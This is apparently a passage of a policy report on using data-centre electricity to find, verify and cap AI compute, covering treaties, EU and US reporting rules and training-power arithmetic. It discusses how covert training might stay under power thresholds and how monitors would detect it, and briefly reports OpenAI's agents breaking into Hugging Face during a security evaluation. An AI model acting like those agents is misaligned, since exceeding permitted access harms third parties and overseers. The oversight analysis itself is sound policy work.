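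Epoch AI's database of AI data centres began with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the AI computing capacity that manufacturers had delivered. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of world AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

Compute may be missing from Epoch AI's data without being secret. Epoch AI leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024 and has not yet listed many sites below 100 MW, which could add up to a lot of compute. It also knows less about countries that publish fewer permits. Globaia's *The Build-out*, an online map that uses Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites are in China and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Epoch AI can still measure a Chinese site once it has found one. In November 2026 it estimated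 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

Governments can find data centres more easily than a nonprofit using commercial images can. Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000, which need about 17 MW, though smaller sites are harder to find.

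### Power data in proposed AI agreements

*Verification of Frontier AI*, by the United Nations Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, considers how rival countries could check each other's claims about AI. It reports that nobody can yet reliably verify the inner workings of an advanced model, but that outsiders could verify how much computing power a developer has, where it is, and how the developer divides it between training and serving users.

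Most of the checks the Board describes involve chips. Countries could track shipments, and the companies that rent out computing power could confirm that a developer had notified its government before starting a large training run. Engineers could also build features into chips that report on their use without revealing the developer's secrets. The most optimistic experts think that making these features work between hostile states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

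Power plays a smaller part. The Board lists energy consumption among the things an inspector could verify. It also describes power meters that engineers could add to existing hardware, along with monitors on the links between chips. The meters would record each chip's energy use over time and detect tampering, but they could not reveal what the chip was computing.

Scher and colleagues go further and draft a full treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the compute used in training and enforce the limits mainly by counting chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, with its location, chip types and serial numbers where available. Countries would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to a registered site,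 which is feasible because one company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips.

Power data would help find undeclared data centres. Satellites can detect substations, transmission lines and waste heat, and inspectors could visit any site with an unexplained large load. Scher and colleagues add that rivals would share electricity data more readily than most intelligence because it is less sensitive. At registered sites, inspectors could measure power, heat and network traffic, use cameras, and rerun declared jobs to see whether the results match.

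The treaty would cover clusters far too small to find from power data. Seventeen H100s draw about 30 kilowatts with cooling, roughly as much as 30 American homes. For clusters near that size, Scher and colleagues would rely on sales records, mandatory reporting, interviews and whistleblowers.

The two proposals give power a similar supporting role, but they are not fully independent, because Scher took part in the expert discussion that informed the Board's brief.

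### What a power reading shows

A meter's highest reading sets a minimum for how much equipment is on site, and a reading close to zero shows that the chips are off. The second use could matter a lot under the MIRI treaty, which requires owners to switch off chips when inspectors can't tell whether the chips are doing forbidden work. Inspectors must then keep checking that the chips stay off, and a meter is well suited to this.

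Readings in between are harder to interpret because idle servers use power too, so the same reading can fit a heavily used site or a mostly idle one. For example, a site might draw 60% of its rated power, with servers that draw 80% when busy, as in the Berkeley Lab forecast. If the servers draw 20% when idle, they are busy two thirds of the time. If they draw 50% when idle, as some industry experts told the lab, they are busy only a third of the time.

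Power readings are also a poor way to tell training from inference. A fast meter could pick up the rapid load swings of chips training in step, but a monthly bill would not show them. Scher and colleagues say measurements from outside a data centre can give only clues about its work, and that real assurance would need inspectors, cameras or features in the chips themselves. Network traffic is more informative than power because, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster links between chips than inference does.

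A power reading also doesn't show which developer is using a rented site. Even Epoch AI's most detailed site studies sometimes can't establish who is using a data centre, or how much of it, because rental terms are often secret.

### Making the data official

Satellite estimates would matter less if owners had to report their electricity use. The European Union already requires this under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024). Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power must report to an EU database by 15 May each year, generally covering the previous calendar year, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). The requirement applies to about 770 facilities, according to IO+'s *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (2026).

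So far, the public can see only totals from this database. In September 2026 the Commission proposed changing that with a label for each site, graded from A to G. A site would need a PUE of 1.15 or less for the top energy-efficiency grade. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the first labels are expected in 2027, after a two-month review by the European Parliament and the Council. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the existing reports have raised problems of confidentiality and commercial sensitivity.

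The United States has no such duty yet. In 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy-statistics agency, used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency mines. It stopped the survey after two mining companies sued, calling it rushed and invasive, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*. In March 2026 the agency tried again with voluntary pilot surveys of data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies to ask (EIA 2026).

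Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley pressed the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) for a mandatory yearly survey of data-centre energy use, and in April the agency replied that it planned one, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The EIA published its proposal on 27 November. About 1,400 respondents would report on data centres of 1 MW or more, and the public can comment until 26 January 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The first survey would follow later that year.

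Other American measures would collect data from utilities. The Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026) describes two. On 1 December Congress passed a bill requiring the EIA to add computing sites to an existing form, and FERC has approved a rule requiring utilities to enter customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) reported that the grid operator PJM had proposed such a register in July.

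| Scheme | Smallest site covered | Equivalent in H100s | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU reporting | 500 kW of IT power | about 345 | in force |
| EIA survey | 1 MW | about 575 | proposed |
| US register of large loads | 50 MW | about 29,000 | FERC has approved it |
| MIRI treaty | just over 16 H100-equivalents | 17 | a proposal by researchers |

The EU and EIA thresholds are low enough to catch any site that could train a frontier model, but the delay in reporting would make a limit on training harder to enforce. A 100-day run that began in Europe in January 2027 would end in April, but the data centre's report for that year would not be due until May 2028.

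Site-level figures would still help outside analysts. Epoch AI has tested its cooling model against a known true value at only two sites, and governments could raise that to hundreds by releasing official data. So far, the European Commission has published its data only in aggregate.

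## Whether a limit on power would limit AI compute

Electricity use helps a government find large AI sites. Limiting AI through electricity is harder, because it works only to the extent that AI progress depends on power. Chips do more computation per watt every year, and better training methods get the same result from less computation. A limit on power would slow the growth of computing a good deal. It would slow improvement in the best models less, and would do very little to stop a single developer from training one.

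### Four kinds of power limit

A fixed cap would limit the electrical capacity of a country's data centres, or only its AI data centres, to a set number of gigawatts. Senator Sanders's moratorium bill comes closest to such a cap, but it would restrict building and upgrading rather than total gigawatts, so operators could keep filling half-empty sites.

A softer, hypothetical cap would let capacity grow as fast as the grid. The nearest real rule is in Singapore, where the government decides how many megawatts to release and when, but it does this to save land and power.

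A power threshold would leave companies free to build but impose duties on any site above a certain size. Texas does this at 75 MW to protect its grid, and the European Union does it at 500 kW to collect data. Using a similar threshold to require safety tests of AI models is hypothetical.

A government could also offer grid access to developers that meet safety conditions. President Biden's January 2025 order offered federal land on such terms. Extending the bargain to ordinary grid connections is hypothetical too. In the United States it would probably need new legislation, because utility regulators have little authority to refuse electricity based on what a model might do.

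### What a cap does to compute

Electricity use equals the FLOP performed times the electricity per FLOP. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses this equation to forecast American electricity demand to 2050. Under a fixed cap on electricity, the number of FLOP can grow only as fast as the electricity per FLOP falls. If chips do 40% more work per watt each year, compute under the cap grows 1.4-fold a year, or 5.4-fold in five years (1.4⁵). At the gain of about 1.3-fold a year that the paper cites for leading chips, compute would grow 3.7-fold in five years.

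Owners get the full gain only by replacing their chips. If they start with new chips and replace a fifth of them each year with that year's best, after five years the average chip does only 3.1 times as much computing per watt as at the start. Owners would probably replace chips faster under a power cap, because an old chip takes up power that a new one could use more efficiently.

This matters for the Sanders bill, which uses the word "upgrading" without defining it. If installing new chips counts as upgrading, computing at existing sites could grow only a little once those sites were full, but if it doesn't, computing there could grow about fivefold in five years on the same power.

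If the cap grew by 3.5% a year, the rate McKinsey projects for American electricity demand, compute would grow about 1.45-fold a year (1.4 × 1.035).

| Case | Compute growth per year | Doubling time | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 1.4× | 25 months | 5.4× |
| Cap growing 3.5% a year | 1.45× | 22 months | 6.4× |
| AI chip sales since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | 98× |
| Largest single site since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months | 390× |

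The two caps would allow similar growth, far below recent trends, but those trends may not last without a cap. Even if AI took all the growth of a US grid growing 3.5% a year, American AI compute would double only about every 11 months. A fixed cap would still more than double that doubling time, but it would prevent much less growth than the table suggests.

A cap on grid connections at today's capacity would also leave data centres room to grow. American data centres use only about half of the capacity they request, so their owners could nearly double their electricity use before reaching the cap.

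A tax on data-centre electricity would probably limit AI compute less than a cap would. When Kim and colleagues varied the price elasticity of AI demand from −0.2, at which a 10% price rise cuts demand by about 2%, to −1.2, electricity demand changed by no more than 5%. Their elasticities are assumptions informed by studies of internet services, but chip rental prices also suggest that a tax would have a limited effect. An H100 uses about one kilowatt and rents for $2.40 an hour, so a tax of 50 cents per kilowatt-hour, about nine times the Houston grid price, would add only a fifth to its hourly cost.

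### Algorithms under a cap

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, close to a threefold efficiency gain each year. There has been no clear sign of a slowdown since. In a LessWrong comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that training methods that became available in 2026 gave about a threefold gain on their own.

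"Effective compute" is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. It measures how much computation the same work would have taken with older algorithms. Under a fixed power cap, it would grow 4.2-fold a year (1.4-fold from compute × 3-fold from algorithms), and under a cap rising 3.5% a year, about 4.3-fold. Without a cap, if compute grew 2.5-fold a year in line with chip sales, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold. The industry would need about seven years under a fixed cap to make the progress it would otherwise make in five.

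That calculation assumes that algorithms improve at the same speed however much compute researchers have, which may not be true. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and OpenAI spent most of its 2024 research compute on experiments rather than final training runs. Under a fixed cap, compute doubles every 25 months instead of every nine. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion, five years of progress would take 2.7 times as long, or almost 14 years.

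A fixed cap would therefore delay that progress by somewhere between two years and nearly nine. Most of the disagreement about compute limits is about where in that range the delay would fall. *My picture of the present in AI* lists both labour and compute for experiments as inputs to algorithmic progress, which puts it between the two extremes. Its guess is that algorithms account for 60–80% of all AI progress, so a cap's effect on algorithmic progress would matter more than the direct loss of training compute.

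AI systems that do research could weaken the link to experiments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the acceleration could come from greater use of AI in research. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders can't check whether a shortage of compute would stop it.

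AI systems that do research run on chips too, so a cap on power would restrain them. It would restrain them less than it would restrain training, because chips have recently improved much faster at running agents than at arithmetic.

### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

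*Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on the company's internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68–0.70.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to this data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 takes a little over five months at the new pace and would take more than three years at the old one. The fit uses at most 13 models, few of them from after February 2026, so the exact ratio is much less certain than the speed-up itself.

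If more compute produced the acceleration, a limit on power might have prevented some of it. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and in smaller part to automation, but does not separate the effect of research from that of compute.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, suggests a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using compute it already had. If so, the rapid fall is partly catching up and should slow. A cap on power imposed in early 2026 would also probably have left OpenAI with enough compute for the jump, because its power capacity had already grown about 9.5-fold in 2024 and 2025, from 0.2 GW to 1.9 GW.

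The curve might also be partly an artefact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has this worry, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models split text into tokens. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the shape. The tokenization change came in 2024, so it could distort the slow early slope, and therefore the sevenfold ratio, but it can't have caused a break in February 2026.

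### How little power a training run needs

Amazon's New Carlisle site could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days on about 1.1 GW. At the same efficiency, a 100-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 5 MW. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties.

| Amount of training compute | Where it appears | Power for a 100-day run | Same run after five years of 40% gains |
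|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | MIRI treaty: monitoring starts | 5 kW | 1 kW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI treaty: ban starts | 0.5 MW | 0.1 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | 5 MW | 1 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | 50 MW | 10 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Grok 4, largest known run | 250 MW | 50 MW |

The power figures could be off by a factor of two, mainly because of the number format. A developer willing to wait 200 days would need half as much power. In most places, grid rules apply only to sites that draw well over 5 MW. The median threshold for a special large-load rate in the United States is 25 MW. A site just under that could complete a training run of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the European compute threshold, in 100 days. A site just under the Texas threshold of 75 MW could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time.

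In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. They include some that advanced the frontier, and many took considerably less. By the arithmetic above, a developer could train such a model on under 50 MW. This weakens the objection that frontier models need far more.

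backslashN called this "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such framework, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that monitors watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier training fits in smaller clusters, a covert project becomes easier and a pause can't last as long.

Nesov replies that Anthropic said "most" models, so its strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. If the first Fable 5 needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the 2026 methods are three times as efficient, matching it now would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching its successor would take more. Both inputs are guesses, but if they are right, a secret project would need tens of megawatts for several months, and an intelligence agency could probably still find it.

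The gap will widen if both trends continue. A training run that needs 50 MW today would need about 10 MW in five years with better chips alone. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, a developer could train an equally capable model on about 40 kW. To keep covering models of a given ability, a regulator would have to cut a power threshold by roughly three quarters every year.

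### Power compared with chips, FLOP and loss

The best limit would restrict frontier training without affecting ordinary cloud computing. A limit on total power does this badly because meter readings don't show whether the servers belong to a bank or an AI developer. Limiting power density works better, since AI servers draw much more power than ordinary ones. ITIF, a Washington technology-policy think tank, puts an ordinary server at about 1 kW and an AI server at about 10 kW in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*. The Sanders bill uses this difference in its test of 20 kW per rack, enough for about two AI servers. A density limit can still cover scientific supercomputers, and it doesn't separate training from serving users.

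| Limit on | Separates AI from ordinary cloud use | Separates training from serving users | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site power | poorly | no | utilities, satellite analysts |
| AI chips | well | no | chipmakers, customs officers, inspectors |
| Training FLOP | well | yes | the developer, or inspectors on site |
| Pretraining loss | well | yes, but misses reinforcement learning | the developer |

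A FLOP limit separates large AI training runs from ordinary computing, since running a shop's website doesn't involve training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. But outsiders can't see how many FLOP a training run uses. Power and chips are easier to observe but less closely tied to the activity that regulators care about.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would regulate both chips and training compute. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would cover retraining models that were already public in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the New Carlisle arithmetic, that training run needs only about 2 MW for 100 days. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs.

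The treaty's chip and FLOP limits support each other. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that owners could keep unregistered, would need more than five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP at 35% utilisation. New Carlisle could do it in a little over an hour. A FLOP ban that left large clusters in place would therefore give inspectors almost no time to react, which is a good reason for the treaty to move chips into monitored facilities. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient algorithms, since such research would steadily loosen the FLOP limits, and no limit on hardware or electricity can substitute for that ban.

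FLOP thresholds already in law are loosening in this way. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone can miss capable models, and that it left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Anthropic supported 10²⁶ as a starting point when it backed SB 53, but since June it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thinks it trains more efficiently.

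OpenAI proposes a limit on loss instead, with developers agreeing not to go below a certain loss until they can monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would account for algorithmic progress automatically, because a better method lowers the loss even if compute stays the same. In a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve and argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

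The main drawback of a limit on loss is that reinforcement learning improves a model without lowering its pretraining loss. In Kaplan's comparison, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a broad index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before, and that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

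Kaplan also warns that developers could game a loss target, and that limiting pretraining alone could push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach agents to chase scores. A power cap has an advantage because both stages of training use electricity, so developers could not avoid the cap by moving work from one to the other.

Kaplan would rather combine several checks, such as tests of finished models, measures of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers also report how they allocate their compute. If the auditors could verify them, these reports would show how compute is divided between training, experiments and serving users, which an electricity meter can't.

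### Objections to a power limit

**Relocation.** Developers who are refused power in one country can build in another, as some did in Singapore's neighbours. A national cap would work better in the United States than in Singapore, because most of the world's new AI compute is installed in the US and few other countries could quickly supply tens of gigawatts. The US could also restrict chip exports to countries without a similar cap, as the Sanders bill would.

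A treaty that capped power equally in the United States and China would restrain the United States but barely affect China, which has plenty of electricity and too few advanced chips. Limits on chips would constrain both countries. Scher and colleagues think a unilateral American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian doubts that this gives a usable rule. Nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, and each sign of Chinese strength, even in resources that aren't critical to frontier AI, becomes a reason to keep going. Qian's argument weakens the claim that competition rules out any cap, but it doesn't show that adopting a cap alone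 would be safe.

Under a cap on total power, each developer would still decide how to divide its power between training models and serving users. OpenAI had about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days needs less than 3% of that. A government would have to cut OpenAI's power by more than 95% to make such a run impossible, and most of the company's service to the public would end before then.

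A cap would still make each training run more expensive. If paying users want more computing than the cap allows, every chip a developer uses for training or experiments costs it revenue. But a company that expects its next model to be worth more than this year's revenue will give up customers before it gives up training, so the cap would restrict the use of AI more than the development of better models.

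**Harm to other users.** AI-focused sites used only about a third of the world's data-centre electricity in 2025. Under a cap on all data centres, companies would compete for the remaining power, and AI developers could outbid most of the others because electricity is a small part of their costs. Banks, hospitals and small cloud customers might lose capacity while frontier training continued. A cap only on AI sites would avoid this, but officials would have to decide which sites count, and many data centres do both AI and other work.

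A regulator that wants to slow AI might present a rule as a grid reliability measure. A court could strike the rule down for exceeding the regulator's powers, and a developer could legitimately avoid it by building its own power plant, which would solve the stated problem. The pretext would also make the public less willing to trust real warnings about the grid. Legislators can avoid these problems by stating the purpose in the law, as the Sanders bill does, but they then have to win a vote on slowing AI.

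**Electricity use as the wrong target.** ITIF argues that electricity consumption becomes a policy problem only if it causes a specific harm, such as higher household bills or a less reliable grid. It notes that data centres will cause less than 10% of the growth in world electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, and it considers bans and caps blunt responses to problems that pricing rules and technical standards could solve. The worldwide share understates the strain in the United States, where data centres account for about half of demand growth. Its argument about the grid is still sound, and someone who worries only about bills has little reason to want a cap.

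ITIF's reasoning doesn't address the concern of someone who thinks AI itself may be dangerous and sees electricity only as a convenient place to intervene. For that person, it is an argument for regulating the danger directly. ITIF also recommends that US agencies develop standard measures of energy per unit of computing work, which a power regulator would need to turn megawatts into an estimate of FLOP.

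### What power has in its favour

Governments could start limiting power soon because utilities already meter every large customer, and regulators approve connections and can enforce their terms. No comparable system exists for counting FLOP, and chips that report their own use may be years away.

Power limits are also slow to undo. If governments limited FLOP but let companies keep building clusters, a developer that broke the agreement could use its whole capacity the same day, and New Carlisle would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in under five days. If governments limited power instead, the developer would first need substations, cooling plant and generators, which take a year or more to build at gigawatt scale. That delay would give other countries time to respond, which is useful even if a cap never prevents a training run.

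The value of a delay depends on how people use it. A two-year delay, the low estimate for a fixed cap over five years, might be enough to write testing standards or negotiate a treaty on chips. It would be worth less if AI companies spent it improving algorithms, because each improvement would weaken a later limit on compute.

Conditional grid access depends least on the link between watts and FLOP. The government doesn't have to ration anything precisely, only to offer something that developers want more than they dislike the conditions. Waiting for power costs a large site far more than the power itself, so a developer promised a connection one year sooner should accept a costly programme of safety tests. The offer is worth less where on-site power is just as quick, because the developer can refuse and use off-grid solar power instead. It would then accept the conditions only if they cost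 less than the extra cost of solar, perhaps $190 million a year for a site with 100,000 H100s in West Texas. Safety testing probably costs less than that, but a condition that delayed a model's release by several months could easily cost more.
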